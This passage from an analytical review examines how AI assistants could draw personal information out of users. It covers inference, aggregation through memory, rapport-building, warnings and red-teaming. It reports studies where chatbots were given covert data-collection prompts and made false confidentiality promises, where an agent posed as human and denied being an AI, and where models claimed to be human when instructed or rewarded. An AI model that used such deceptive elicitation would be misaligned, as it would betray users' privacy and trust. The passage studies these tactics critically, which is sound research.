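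The paper concludes that users failed to detect the manipulation, based mainly on the fact that they rated the adaptive chatbot about as highly as the one without strategies on trust, satisfaction and ease of use. This evidence is thin because both chatbots had the same hidden aim, and with about six people in each group, even a substantial drop in trust might not reach statistical significance. Some users did complain that the less adaptive chatbots went off topic, which may be how a badly placed question looks to someone who doesn't suspect a motive.

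### Guessing instead of asking

An assistant may not need to ask the sensitive question if it can work out the answer. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied this ability with social deduction games, in which players try to discover what others are hiding. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, one of its researchers says that 16,000 people took part and that AI systems were "superhuman" at extracting secret information. AISI's review *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) also lists inference alongside persuasion among the abilities the institute's studies have demonstrated.

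"Superhuman" here means better than people, and the talk gives no success rates, so the margin could be narrow. An AI player could have won by asking good questions as well as by guessing from what people volunteered.

The participants had an incentive to hide their information from an AI partner, which makes the game a hard test. Assistant users have no such incentive and usually volunteer the facts that an inference needs. But the game is also easier than real life in one way, because the player knows that there is a secret and what kind it is, while an assistant helping with a shopping list doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

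Games between AI systems are less informative. In *The Chameleon*, a board game, all the players except one know a secret word and give hints about it, and the remaining player tries to guess it. According to the Center for Autonomy at UT Austin's *Study Shows Strategic Weakness in AI During Deception Games* (2025), AI players guessed the word about 87% of the time. But the players giving the hints were also AI systems and tended to reveal too much, so the same guesser would presumably do worse against people who are better at giving vague hints.

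Inference also combines easily with Scharff's method. Suppose a user asks an assistant for a monthly budget and mentions a rented flat, a long commute and two children at nursery. The assistant can guess the household's income from these facts and build the budget around it. If the guess is roughly right, the user may let it stand. If it's wrong, the user has good reason to correct it, because the budget would otherwise be useless. Either way, the assistant learns the income without asking for it, though an honest assistant might do the same to save the user some typing.

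### Adding up the answers

Aggregation requires storing the user's answers, and many assistants now have a memory that can do this. In a simple version, the assistant saves something the user said as a short note, such as "is training for a marathon". When the user starts a new conversation, the software gives the model the stored notes along with the new question. The model can then use a fact from January in a reply in June, even if the user hasn't mentioned it since.

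Yildirim reports on a study led by Abhisek Dash in which 80 people obtained their ChatGPT histories under European privacy law and donated them to the researchers. The researchers found 2,050 memory entries in the conversations of 65 of these people, or about 32 per person. ChatGPT had created or updated 96% of the entries without an explicit request from the user, and 52% contained information about the user's psychological state, such as their emotions, beliefs or intentions.

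People willing to request and donate their chat histories may not be typical users, so the figure of 32 entries could be far off for others. The 96% is less likely to depend on who donated, since it mostly reflects how the software works.

Most of the entries came directly from what users had said, but some were inferences. One user asked for bands similar to Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. This is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been choosing music for a friend's party. The same kind of guess about an illness or a debt could do harm, and a user who never saw it couldn't correct it.

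In June 2026, OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT, which had mainly kept a list of information about the user. It now combines information from past conversations into a profile that it keeps up to date, including the user's preferences, goals and circumstances.

Suppose someone asks an assistant in January for recipes low in potassium. In February they ask for help writing to their employer to request three mornings off every week, and in March they ask for a holiday cottage within half an hour of a large hospital. The user never mentions an illness, and the assistant needs each detail to do the job. Together, the details strongly suggest that the user has kidney failure and receives dialysis. The assistant could become more certain in April by asking how much fluid the user may drink in a day, which would seem a natural question about a meal plan.

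An investigator who read any one of these conversations would find nothing wrong with it, so monitoring has to track what an assistant collects over time. Users face a similar problem. They can decide whether they mind revealing a single fact, but to judge what it adds, they would have to remember everything they had told the assistant in the past year and work out what a stranger could conclude from it.

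The donated histories show what ChatGPT stored, mostly from conversations users started for their own reasons. They don't show that it asks questions in order to fill in its profiles. But the profile can serve purposes the user didn't have in mind when answering. Yildirim describes how advice about health could affect the financial advice the same chatbot gives later, the sort of flow between settings that can violate contextual integrity. ChatGPT has also carried advertising since February 2026, and it can use memories to help choose advertisements for users who have enabled personalisation. OpenAI says that advertisers can't see the memories or the conversations.

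Users can read a summary of the information ChatGPT has about them, but OpenAI acknowledges that the summary doesn't necessarily include everything the system has or uses. Even someone who checks it before answering a question can't be sure what the next harmless detail will reveal when combined with the information ChatGPT already has.

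## Reciprocity, rapport and attachment

When someone tells them something personal, people tend to share something personal in return. A passenger on a long train journey who mentions a divorce will often hear about the other passenger's divorce. This reciprocity helps to build rapport, the feeling of getting on well with somebody, which can turn into attachment over weeks. A human pretexter can exploit all of this by inventing a personal story, such as a divorce. An assistant differs from a human pretexter because it has no private life to share, and its users know that.

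### A computer that goes first

Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, found that consumers were more likely to give a computer intimate information about themselves when the computer had first disclosed something about itself. The order of the questions also made a difference. In a second experiment, Moon found evidence that such an exchange can affect how people behave in later interactions. A computer could disclose something about itself without lying, for example by saying that it sometimes crashes without warning.

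A 2022 replication of Nass's politeness experiment failed to reproduce its result. Moon's participants had little more experience with conversational computers than Nass's did, so her finding needs support from studies using newer machines.

Some of that support comes from *Dialoging Resonance* (Liang, Shi and colleagues, 2021), in which 372 people chatted with a bot about films and COVID-19. One version of the bot disclosed only facts about itself, another added opinions, and a third added emotions. A fourth matched whatever level the user had reached. Users disclosed at a higher level when the bot expressed emotions throughout. They also found it warmer and were more inclined to accept its recommendations. The paper also describes an earlier study on sensitive topics, in which people shared deeper thoughts and feelings with a chatbot that did the same than with a more reserved one.

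The scale in this experiment ranks facts lowest and emotions highest, so a home address would count as a low-level disclosure and a fear of horror films as a high-level one. That ranking makes sense for studying how relationships form, but a data thief's would be nearly the reverse. The bot's emotions were also invented, which makes disclosing them a small pretext. In one sample line, the bot says it is too scared to watch horror films.

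By contrast, *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026) reports a more recent experiment in which people working on tasks with a robot disclosed less overall when the robot disclosed more about itself. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). Being asked had a much larger effect. The odds of a higher disclosure score were about five times as great when the robot had prompted the person.

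The coefficient for the robot's talkativeness is −0.46, and the coefficient for its interaction with prompting is 0.45, so the two nearly cancel. If the researchers coded their variables in the usual way, a talkative robot seems to have reduced what people volunteered but made no difference to what they said when it asked them something. In that case, talking about itself first would not help an assistant obtain a particular fact.

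Differences in what the machine discloses may explain part of the disagreement. According to a review of earlier work in *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026), the benefits depend on whether the disclosure is relevant to the conversation and seems appropriate. People judged the chatbots' questions similarly, by whether they fit the conversation.

### Humanlike words and humanlike faces

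An assistant can also seem personable without disclosing anything. The humanlike bank chatbot, Alex, got more people to agree to a feedback questionnaire, but that was a request for time, not personal information. Chen, Li and Ham (2024), in *Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues*, found that people were more willing to disclose personal information to a chatbot with a humanlike conversational style, apparently in part because they felt more secure. People were also more willing when the chatbot's picture and style matched, with both seeming human or both mechanical.

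The experiment used a hypothetical scenario, so it measured what people thought they would do. The earlier studies that Chen and colleagues review had conflicting results. People disclosed more to a faceless agent than to one with a humanlike face in one study, but more to the most human-looking chatbot in another.

A study by Sah and Peng could reconcile some of these results. Humanlike pictures on a website made people more conscious of how they appeared to others, which reduced disclosure, while humanlike language increased it. Most assistants write like a person but have no face. On Sah and Peng's account, this is the best combination for getting people to disclose information, whereas Chen and colleagues' account treats it as a mismatch that should work less well. Neither experiment used an assistant that participants already relied on, and regular users probably no longer notice their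 assistant's logo.

### Four instructions on three models

Zhan and colleagues compared rapport with blunter methods in their trial with 502 people. They wrote four system prompts and ran each on three freely available models, which made twelve chatbots. They randomly assigned 40 to 45 participants to each chatbot and let them talk about any topic they liked.

The benign chatbot had a default instruction to hold a conversation. The direct one asked for personal information at every opportunity. The benefit-first one dealt with the user's request and then asked for personal information. The reciprocal one did the same and also responded with sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences, avoided judging the user and promised confidentiality.

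| Chatbot | Personal data collected | Trust, compared with benign | Confirmed cases of faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Most (tied) | Lower | 16 (40%) |
| Benefit-first | Most (tied) | Lower | 17 (42.5%) |
| Reciprocal | Less, but more than benign | No significant difference | 4 (10%) |
| Benign | Least, mostly near zero | – | 3 (7.5%) |

The direct and benefit-first chatbots may have tied because they behaved alike. In 54% of its conversations, the direct chatbot also dealt with the user's request before asking for anything, although its instructions didn't mention this. Participants still found it more intrusive, expressing discomfort in about a third of its conversations and a fifth of those with the benefit-first chatbot. One participant wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated".

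Nobody reported that kind of discomfort with the reciprocal chatbot, but a few participants called its stories inauthentic or unnecessary. One objected that the chatbot didn't need the information because it was "just an AI". Nobody complained about its supportive tone. Zhan and colleagues suggest that a more sophisticated version could adapt to each user and leave out the stories for those who dislike them.

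The reciprocal chatbot is therefore a poor test of Moon's finding, despite its name. It told stories about other people, whereas Moon's computer disclosed something about itself. It also used several tactics at once, and any of them could explain why people trusted it. The promise of confidentiality is a strong candidate because it addresses the worry that a personal question raises. That promise was also a lie in the scenario the researchers were simulating, where the operator collects the answers. If it explains most of the trust, the result is evidence about false assurances and has little to do with rapport.

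The largest model, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, collected significantly more personal information than the two smaller ones. Participants were more likely to say that it asked for too much, perhaps because it often put several questions in a row, but they didn't trust it significantly less. The smallest, from the French company Mistral, typically asked for personal information in the first two or three exchanges, then stopped following the instruction and just answered questions. All three models are now old, and current ones follow long instructions more reliably, so the trial may understate how much models would collect with the same system prompts today.

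### What "most effective" means

In their abstract, Zhan and colleagues call strategies based on the social nature of privacy, meaning the reciprocal chatbot, "the most effective". The table shows that this is wrong when measured by the amount of information collected. The claim is defensible only if effectiveness includes avoiding suspicion and getting true answers. They put it better in their limitations section, where they write that the reciprocal chatbots drew out "less but more truthful data".

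The evidence for "more truthful" is reasonable but indirect. After the chat, participants reported whether they had given false information, and those who had talked to the reciprocal chatbot were no more likely to say they had than those who had talked to the benign one. The researchers then randomly sampled 70 participants who admitted giving false information and 70 who said they had been truthful. They checked any demographic details these people had given the chatbot against the recruitment platform's records. Of the 41 people they could check who admitted giving false information, 40 had done so. Of the 20 they could check who said they had been truthful, 17 had given accurate details.

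The table gives the 40 confirmed cases as counts, not rates. The researchers could only catch someone giving false information if that person mentioned a detail the platform also held, such as an age. People who talked to the benign chatbot rarely mentioned such details, so the similar figures for the reciprocal and benign chatbots (four cases and three) don't establish that their users were equally honest. The gap between the reciprocal chatbot and the two blunter ones is more convincing evidence of a difference in honesty, because most users of all three gave details.

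Even so, a chatbot that is told fewer lies doesn't necessarily collect more true information. If a direct chatbot collected ten details from a user, three of them false, and a reciprocal chatbot collected six true ones, the direct chatbot would have more correct information (seven details against six), though its operator couldn't tell which seven to believe. Zhan and colleagues don't report how many true details each chatbot collected, so we can't tell from the trial which collected more.

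Trust might matter more outside the laboratory. The participants were paid for a single session of about 20 minutes, so they had little reason to quit if the chatbot annoyed them. An ordinary user who feels interrogated can close the window and not come back. Over several months, an assistant that people like could collect more than a blunt one because they keep using it. This is a reasonable guess, but a single-session trial can't test it.

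### The comparison with a web form

Only 12 of the 50 people who saw Zhan and colleagues' optional form (24%) entered anything, compared with more than 90% disclosure to the data-seeking chatbots. This gap exaggerates the effect of the chatbots' tactics. The researchers recruited the form group separately instead of assigning people at random to the form or a chatbot. They compared it with only two of the twelve chatbots, the benefit-first and reciprocal versions on the largest model, chosen because they had been the most successful. The form also had a button for continuing without providing any data, whereas a chatbot user who wants to refuse has to ignore a question or type a refusal.

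The response rates of 6% for the form and more than 80% for the chatbots measure different things. The form's rate is the share of people who completed every field, while the chatbots' rates are the average share of personal questions that people answered (84% for one chatbot and 88% for the other). Someone could skip several questions and still answer about that share.

Four of the 12 people who used the form also gave false details, including all three who completed every field. As far as the records could show, only eight of the 50 gave the form entirely accurate information.

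The difference in depth is harder to dismiss. The form ended with an open question, and the three people who answered it wrote things like "I like country music". A participant who asked the reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon advice told it when and where the wedding would be, how old the couple were when they met, and that the participant's mother opposed the marriage, which no form would have asked about.

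### A week with a friend who wasn't real

Rapport takes longer than 20 minutes to develop, and criminals who depend on it expect to spend weeks building it. In romance-baiting scams, they befriend or court someone by text message and then persuade them to put money into a fake investment platform. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could do the befriending.

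In one study, researchers asked volunteers to exchange WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a trained human and the other was a software agent running mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The volunteers thought both were people. The agent delayed its replies, made small typing errors and pretended to be ill on the fourth day. If anyone asked, it denied being an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

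The AI's request succeeded with 46% of participants and the human's with 18%. Only 22 people completed the study, so these percentages represent about ten people and four people. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 27% to 65% for the AI and 7% to 39% for the human.

The same 22 people received both requests, so a proper test of the difference requires knowing how many agreed to one and refused the other. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but don't report this number. If all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. If one of the four refused the AI, that rises to 7%, above the usual 5% threshold. The AI probably did better, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

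Several features of the study could also explain the gap. The human partner recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app it claimed to have helped improve. The AI had mentioned this work two days earlier, so agreeing could feel like doing a friend a favour. The human partners took part as one of their regular work duties, after six hours of training. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, perhaps because it was better company or more attentive. Both partners had also introduced themselves as part of the study team, which gave participants a good reason to think the app was safe.

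Participants trusted the AI more overall (p = 0.007) and found it easier to confide in. However, the difference was not significant on the one scale that measured how comfortable they felt sharing personal details (p = 0.085).

### What changes when people know it is an AI

The agent in the romance-scam experiment posed as a human, so the result doesn't apply directly to an assistant that people know is software. Such an assistant would gain little sympathy by claiming to have a fever. One participant said afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real", which suggests that the friendship depended partly on the lie that the agent was human.

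Other parts of the agent's appeal don't depend on a false identity. Participants described it as a good listener who took an interest in everything they said, and an assistant can be attentive and always available while disclosing that it is an AI. The researchers asked participants whether knowing about the AI would have changed their responses, but don't report the answers. Repeating the experiment with the same agent labelled as an AI would show how much of the 46% remains.

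The request was also to install an app, which reveals little about the person who does it. In real scams of this kind, the personal questions come early. A trafficking victim whom a syndicate had forced to work on such scams told Gressel and colleagues that workers had to collect personal details in the first few conversations, including the target's name, age, job, city, family background, daily schedule and investment experience. The scammers used these details to decide whether the target was worth pursuing. The weeks of affection came afterwards and were meant to get the money.

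This fits the chatbot trial, in which the chatbot collected plenty of ordinary details within one conversation by asking blunt questions. Rapport may be unnecessary for learning someone's age and job. It could still help draw out what people keep from a new acquaintance, but neither study tested that separately.

### Four weeks with a warm or cold AI

The best evidence on attachment to an AI that people know is an AI comes from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

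The researchers varied how hard the model tried to form a relationship by using a steering vector, a pattern added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. At one extreme the model was formal and distant, and at the other it joked, simulated emotions, gradually disclosed things about itself and claimed to have had personal experiences. The researchers also assigned some people to discuss emotional and personal topics and others to discuss British politics.

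Warm models made people more attached. When conversations ended, participants with warm models rated their sadness about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than those with cold models. Attachment peaked with moderately warm models and fell with the most effusive ones. People also became more distressed about parting as the month went on, while the warm models became less enjoyable. People found warm models 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye.

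The trial measured attachment but did not measure what personal information people disclosed. It did ask how comfortable they felt sharing such information. Comfort averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions, well above the other signs of attachment. Warm models raised it by only 2.5 points over cold ones, even though their manner included the kind of self-disclosure Moon had studied. Discussing emotional matters instead of politics had a larger effect, raising comfort by 6.7 points on average, and the gap grew from about 4 points in the first week to 9 in the last.

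On these figures, an operator who wanted people to feel comfortable disclosing personal information would gain more from steering the conversation to personal subjects than from giving the assistant a charming personality. Most people were fairly comfortable even with the cold models. Attachment might also make a question harder to refuse for someone who would hate to lose the assistant, but Kirk and colleagues didn't test this.

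### Counting what people disclose

Feelings of comfort don't reliably predict behaviour, so a study that counted disclosures is a useful check. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to seek relationship advice from an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version of the AI remembered the earlier conversations, another had a profile of the user based on a long questionnaire, and a third had no personal information.

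Participants felt closer to the AI and disclosed more each day, whichever version they had. The average count of disclosures was about three. Between the first day and the last, it rose by roughly 0.6 with the version that had no personal information and 1.0 with the version that had memory. The researchers set the topics for each day, which may partly explain the rise in every group. But all the groups had the same topics, so the topics can't explain why the count rose faster with memory.

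Memory had a small effect, which the researchers treat as exploratory. The average over the week was 3.3 disclosures with memory and 3.0 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.052). The effect doesn't seem to come from rapport, because people felt no closer to the version with memory than to the others. Being able to pick up yesterday's conversation may give people more to talk about. The version with a profile had a good deal of information about its users, but their disclosures didn't rise significantly faster than those of people whose AI had none.

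Participants' ratings of how deep and intimate their conversations had been didn't differ between the versions. Akbulut and colleagues see a tension between what people perceive and what they do, as with the informants who underestimated how much they had told an interviewer using Scharff's technique. The comparison is weak, though, because a difference of about a third of a disclosure per conversation is too small for most people to notice, however well they judge themselves.

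After the week, participants were also more likely to say that it was acceptable to seek advice, care or friendship from a chatbot, but the largest shift was towards accepting that people share intimate information with one. This shift was about the same with and without memory or a profile, and it happened even though the researchers had set out to study personalised advice, not to draw out information.

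## What users notice, and whether warnings help

Someone who gets a scam call about fraud on their bank account has several chances to notice the deception. They weren't expecting the call, their real bank wouldn't need their PIN, and the caller is rushing them and doesn't want them to hang up. If they do hang up, they can call the number printed on their card to check. A person who asks an assistant for help with a budget gets almost none of these chances, because they started the conversation themselves, nobody is rushing them, and a question about their salary fits the task.

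### Believing by default

The communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory explains why such signs matter. Levine calls anything that makes people suspicious a trigger. Without one, they don't consider that someone might be lying.

In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine (2021) writes that participants in psychology experiments almost never suspect research assistants who pose as fellow participants. People asked to sort lies from truths get about 54% right, according to Levine's *When to believe lies*, compared with 50% for guessing. They catch hardly any lies when nobody has raised the subject of lying.

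Triggers for suspicion include an obvious motive to lie, a shifty manner, a statement the listener already knows to be false, and a tip-off from somebody else. An assistant rarely supplies any of these. Unlike a car salesman's motive, an operator's motive for collecting salary data isn't visible to the user. The assistant's manner doesn't change when it asks a sensitive question, and it needs no false statement to justify a question that fits the task. A tip-off has to come from outside the conversation. Within the conversation, the main remaining warning sign is a question that doesn't fit the task, which users noticed in the trial by Zhan and colleagues.

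Levine's theory is about statements, but it can reasonably be applied to an assistant's questions. Although a question is neither true nor false, it usually implies that the asker needs the answer for the task at hand, and a user who answers has accepted that implication. Applying the theory this way does go beyond the experiments behind it.

Some researchers doubt that belief is the default. *Lie–truth judgments*, by Levine and Street, compares truth-default theory with a rival account, which holds that people adapt to whatever information they have. The two theories predict much the same behaviour. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a more serious challenge, a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants which found that people online more often rejected true information than accepted false information.

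That finding concerns what people believe, not what they reveal. Users can doubt what an assistant tells them and still give it personal information. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with chatbots, 31 participants wrote that they distrusted chatbots by default and 19 that they trusted them. The distrustful participant the paper quotes was worried about wrong answers. Another 149 participants didn't mention trust, as Levine's theory would predict, although they may just have had other things to say.

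### A leaflet and a telephone call

If a tip-off is the trigger that other people can supply, warnings should help. Bullée, Montoya and colleagues (2016), in *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, tested this on 48 researchers at the University of Twente. A student phoned each researcher, said their computer was sending spam, and offered to help fix it at once. The fix required the researcher to open an untrusted website, enter their full employee number, then download and run a program.

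Some departments received an emailed leaflet on how telephone scammers work, how to spot them and what to do. Staff there also got a card holder printed with a reminder to verify requests and report incidents. One set of departments received these a week before the calls, and another two weeks before.

| Material the employee remembered receiving | Employees | Followed the caller's instructions |
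|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 12 (46.15%) |
| Leaflet or card holder, one week earlier | 11 | 1 (9.09%) |
| Leaflet or card holder, two weeks earlier | 11 | 6 (54.55%) |

Bullée and colleagues conclude that awareness campaigns reduce vulnerability only in the short term, but their groups are too small to support this well. The paper reports a significant difference (p = 0.031) between people tested one week after receiving the material and people who received none, using a test that is unreliable for groups this small. Fisher's exact test, which suits them better, gives a p-value of about 0.06 for that difference and about the same for the difference between one week and two.

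The researchers also didn't compare the groups they had originally assigned, because they counted anyone who couldn't recall the leaflet as never having received it. They had planned to give it to two-thirds of the potential participants, which would be about 32 of the 48, but only 22 remembered it. Around ten of the 26 people in the first row had therefore probably received the leaflet and forgotten it. People who remember a leaflet about scams may be more careful to begin with, which would make the leaflet look more effective than it is.

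Everyone in the two-week row remembered the material, though they may have forgotten the details or failed to connect them with the call. The result is at least as likely to be due to chance. The researchers had assigned the material by department, and the 48 people came from only nine research groups, so one unusually trusting group could have made much of the difference. With the two informed rows combined, 7 of 22 people complied (32%), and the difference between that and 46% could easily be chance.

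CREST gives different rates, 17% with the information and 40% without, possibly because the team apparently kept calling until it reached the 92 employees in Bullee's thesis. CREST also reports that the benefit disappeared over time. The best support for leaflets comes from the office-key experiment, where employees who had received similar material were less likely to hand over their keys.

### A warning in the shopping street

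Junger and colleagues (2017), in *Priming and warnings are not effective to prevent social engineering attacks*, tested whether warnings make people disclose less personal information. They questioned visitors to the shopping district of a medium-sized Dutch town, of whom 79.1% gave their email address and 43.5% gave nine digits of their 18-digit bank account number. Among those who had shopped online, about nine in ten also named the shop and what they had bought.

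The researchers tested two protections: questions that brought the dangers of social engineering to mind (priming) and a warning against disclosing personal information. Neither made a difference, and there were signs that the warning did harm.

Forgetting can't explain why the warning failed. The participants were passing shoppers, so any warning must have come in the same encounter as the questions. If warnings fail mainly because people forget them, this one should have worked better than a leaflet handed out a week earlier.

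A better explanation is the advice each warning gave. The Twente leaflet described a particular kind of caller and how staff should respond. Advice not to disclose personal information doesn't help people tell a bad request from the many harmless ones. People often give shops their email address, and anyone who followed the advice literally could hardly buy anything online.

The source of the warning may also have mattered. In Twente the employer gave it through the departmental secretaries, whereas in the street it presumably came from the people asking for the bank details. Someone who urges caution seems responsible, which could explain the signs that the warning did harm. Privacy policies may have a similar effect, since people sometimes trust a website more, and so disclose more, when it displays one.

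The requests also differed. Running a stranger's program at work is odd, so a warning only has to strengthen an existing doubt, whereas filling in a form for a researcher is ordinary and raises less doubt to begin with. Since the telephone result may be due to chance, there may be little difference to explain.

An assistant's question has more in common with the street survey. The assistant asks for information rather than action, the user has already agreed to take part, and the company that wants the answers usually writes the warning. A line under the chat box telling users not to share sensitive information will therefore probably have little effect. However, *Contextualizing interviews to detect verbal cues to truths and deceit* summarises a survey of fraud victims and near-victims in which knowledge of fraud had helped the near-victims about half the time.

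### What suspicion costs

Warnings can also make people too suspicious. Levine and a colleague found in 1990 that warning people that they might be deceived made them less inclined to believe others, though they still leaned towards belief. Later work showed that suspicion helps people recognise lies but makes them worse at recognising truths. In laboratory tests, the gains and losses roughly cancel out.

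Outside the laboratory, most statements are honest, so a warning can do more harm than good. Suppose an assistant asks someone 200 personal questions in a year, and four of them are pretexts. A warning that leads the user to refuse half of the pretexts and a tenth of the honest questions would prevent two bad disclosures, but also about twenty useful answers. Most people would soon start ignoring it, so a useful warning has to flag particular questions.

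### Labels and alerts in the chat

Carmichael, Poirier and colleagues (2022) tried labelling individual questions in *Users’ Information Disclosure Behaviors during Interactions with Chatbots*. In a laboratory, 19 people talked to chatbots to set up profiles on six fictional websites, including a dating site, an insurance company and a travel agency. On some sites, a sticker beside the chatbot marked each question as general or sensitive. On some sites, another sticker showed whether most other people had answered the question.

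People disclosed less when a question was sensitive, and the researchers report that labeling a question's sensitivity also affected what people disclosed. They had expected a "sensitive" label to reduce disclosure and a "general" label to increase it. If the labels work that way, a dishonest operator could label every question "general."

The evidence for the label is weak even for a study of 19 people. Each combination of stickers appeared on only one website, so an apparent effect of the sticker could be an effect of the site. For example, a dating site's sensitive questions may put people off more than an insurer's. The researchers tried to prevent this by using ratings from 316 other people to choose equally sensitive questions for every site. Their checks for differences between the sites gave p-values of 0.041 and 0.042, which they interpret as no significant difference. Both are significant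 at the usual 5% threshold, so the questions weren't equally sensitive.

A tool on the user's own device could check a message before it is sent, without relying on the operator's honesty. Researchers are developing the software to do this. *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) reports that Su and colleagues built a model that detects private details in what users type to a chatbot, and that Meisenbacher and colleagues found that language models can reliably assess how private a text is, even though people often disagree about it. Neither result shows whether users will remove a private detail, such as a phone number, when the tool suggests it.

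Such a tool could alert the user or rewrite the message. An alert is a trigger in Levine's sense, and it comes while the user can still act on it. But users could quickly tire of alerts, because they discuss private matters with assistants on purpose. Rewriting doesn't depend on the user becoming suspicious. If someone asks for help with a letter to their landlord and includes their full name, street and date of birth, the tool could replace these with placeholders and afterwards restore the details the letter needs.

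Neither version can do much to protect details that the task requires. A tax calculation, for example, would be wrong if the tool changed the user's income. Both versions would also miss a sensitive fact that emerges from several harmless messages, like the kidney patient's requests for recipes and a holiday cottage. A tool that reads only the user's messages can judge how private a detail is, but not whether the assistant had a good reason to ask for it.

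### What people say they keep back

Users often say they are already careful. Gumusel and colleagues surveyed 267 chatbot users in the United States, recruited through social media and personal contacts. About 61% felt uncomfortable sharing personal information with a chatbot. When asked which details they were most hesitant to share, 94.8% chose credit card numbers, 91.4% social security numbers, 82.8% phone numbers and 70% medical information. Only 28.8% chose income.

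The survey also asked about preferences, and 35.3% of respondents hesitated to name a favourite family member, compared with 5.3% for a favourite snack. These answers suggest that people are more protective of their relatives than of their own tastes. The paper's text treats the higher figure as greater willingness to share, but the question asked about hesitation.

In *'AI is from the devil.'*, Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues (2025) surveyed 422 people, including some who didn't use chatbots, and asked the users what they had shared. The users said they rarely shared identifiers or login details but often shared information about their health, lifestyle, standard of living and opinions.

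The surveys agree on identifiers but seem to disagree on health, probably because of how the questions are worded. Most people hesitate to share "medical information", which sounds like a hospital file. Someone who asks an assistant why their knee hurts after a run is also sharing medical information, but it doesn't feel that way to them.

Even the agreement on identifiers may not hold when a chatbot is directed to obtain them. Zhang and colleagues' chatbots never obtained proof of identity when they weren't directed to seek any particular information, but often did when directed to seek it. This suggests that people withhold these details partly because they aren't normally asked for them.

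The telephone experiment shows an even larger gap between what people say and do. CREST reports that when Bullee surveyed academic researchers in the Netherlands, none said they would install software for an unknown caller. Yet 19 of the 48 employees who got the call (40%) did. The survey's respondents weren't necessarily the people called, but both groups were Dutch academics. So although surveys about withholding information give a reasonable idea of which details people consider private, they predict poorly whether people would protect those details.

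Users also don't seem to look for protection elsewhere. On a scale from 1 to 5, Gumusel and colleagues' respondents averaged 2.38 for reading chatbots' privacy policies and 2.30 for feeling well informed about how chatbots handle data.

### Asking who is there

A suspicious user can ask the assistant directly. *RealityTest* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI Security Institute, examined the simplest version of the question, whether the other party is a person or an AI.

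Researchers first gave 784 people from 49 countries imaginary conversations and asked what they would say to find out whether the other party was an AI. Only 31% of the 3,152 replies asked directly. Another 18% asked personal questions, such as whether the other party was married, and 11% proposed a test, such as a video call. About 3% tried a trick that works on AI systems, and 37% didn't explicitly probe.

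Some people in that last group had misunderstood the task, while others sought confirmation elsewhere or ended the conversation. But everyone had been told to find out. Presumably fewer real users would ask, since they get no such instruction. Direct questions were rarest in the scenarios involving deception, where an honest answer would have been most useful. In dating scenarios, people may have been afraid of offending a real match.

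The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent. The share of replies that admitted to being an AI ranged from 8% to 92% across models. OpenAI's GPT-4o admitted it in 13% of replies and its later GPT-5.1 in 86%. The wording of the question explained 26% of the variation and the choice of model 18%, so a user who gets an evasive answer might get a clearer one by rephrasing the question.

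Rephrasing the question is unlikely to help much if the operator has forbidden an honest answer. When researchers added one sentence to the system prompt telling the three most candid text models and the three most candid speech models never to say they were AI, disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 admitted to being an AI nearly 90% of the time with no role to play, but less than 5% with that instruction. In *Is This a Bot?*, Wynne found that all eight flagship models tested would conceal what they were if the operator told them to. Seven claimed to be human without any such instruction when the task rewarded it.

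Users might not become more careful even if an assistant honestly says it is an AI. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) describes research in which people trusted an application more when they knew it used AI, as the machine heuristic would predict. Users of an ordinary assistant would need to know who receives their answers and why the assistant is asking, which *RealityTest* doesn't cover.

An operator's plans for the information are probably easier to hide than the fact that the assistant is an AI. A model that denies being an AI contradicts something it learned in training, but its only information about the operator's plans comes from the system prompt. The operator can write a prompt that tells the assistant to ask for the name of the user's employer without mentioning that the operator sells a list of those names. If the user then asks why the name is needed, even a model trained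 never to lie could mislead them by giving a plausible reason, because it hasn't been told the real one.

Someone who doubts a caller who claims to be from their bank can check by ringing the bank. A user could check an assistant's questions by giving the same task to another company's assistant. If the second assistant draws up a good savings plan without asking for the employer's name, the first probably didn't need it. This takes time and also gives a second company the user's rent, salary and debts.

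## Red-teaming an assistant for elicitation

A company or regulator can also compare two assistants on the same task to see whether one draws out too much personal information. Unlike a user, they can give one assistant a hidden aim, such as learning the user's employer, and see whether it succeeds. This is a form of red-teaming, or testing a system by trying to produce the harm one wants to prevent.

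Elicitation succeeds only if the model tries to draw out personal information and the user provides it. Testers can easily study whether the model tries by running it many times and reading its output, but they need people to study whether users answer. The two results can differ, because constant questions may put people off, while a single well-placed question may get an answer from almost everybody.

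### A covert goal and ten thousand people

Google DeepMind has measured both parts for manipulation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine experiments on the model Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. (This is a different study from the one on relationship advice by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues.)

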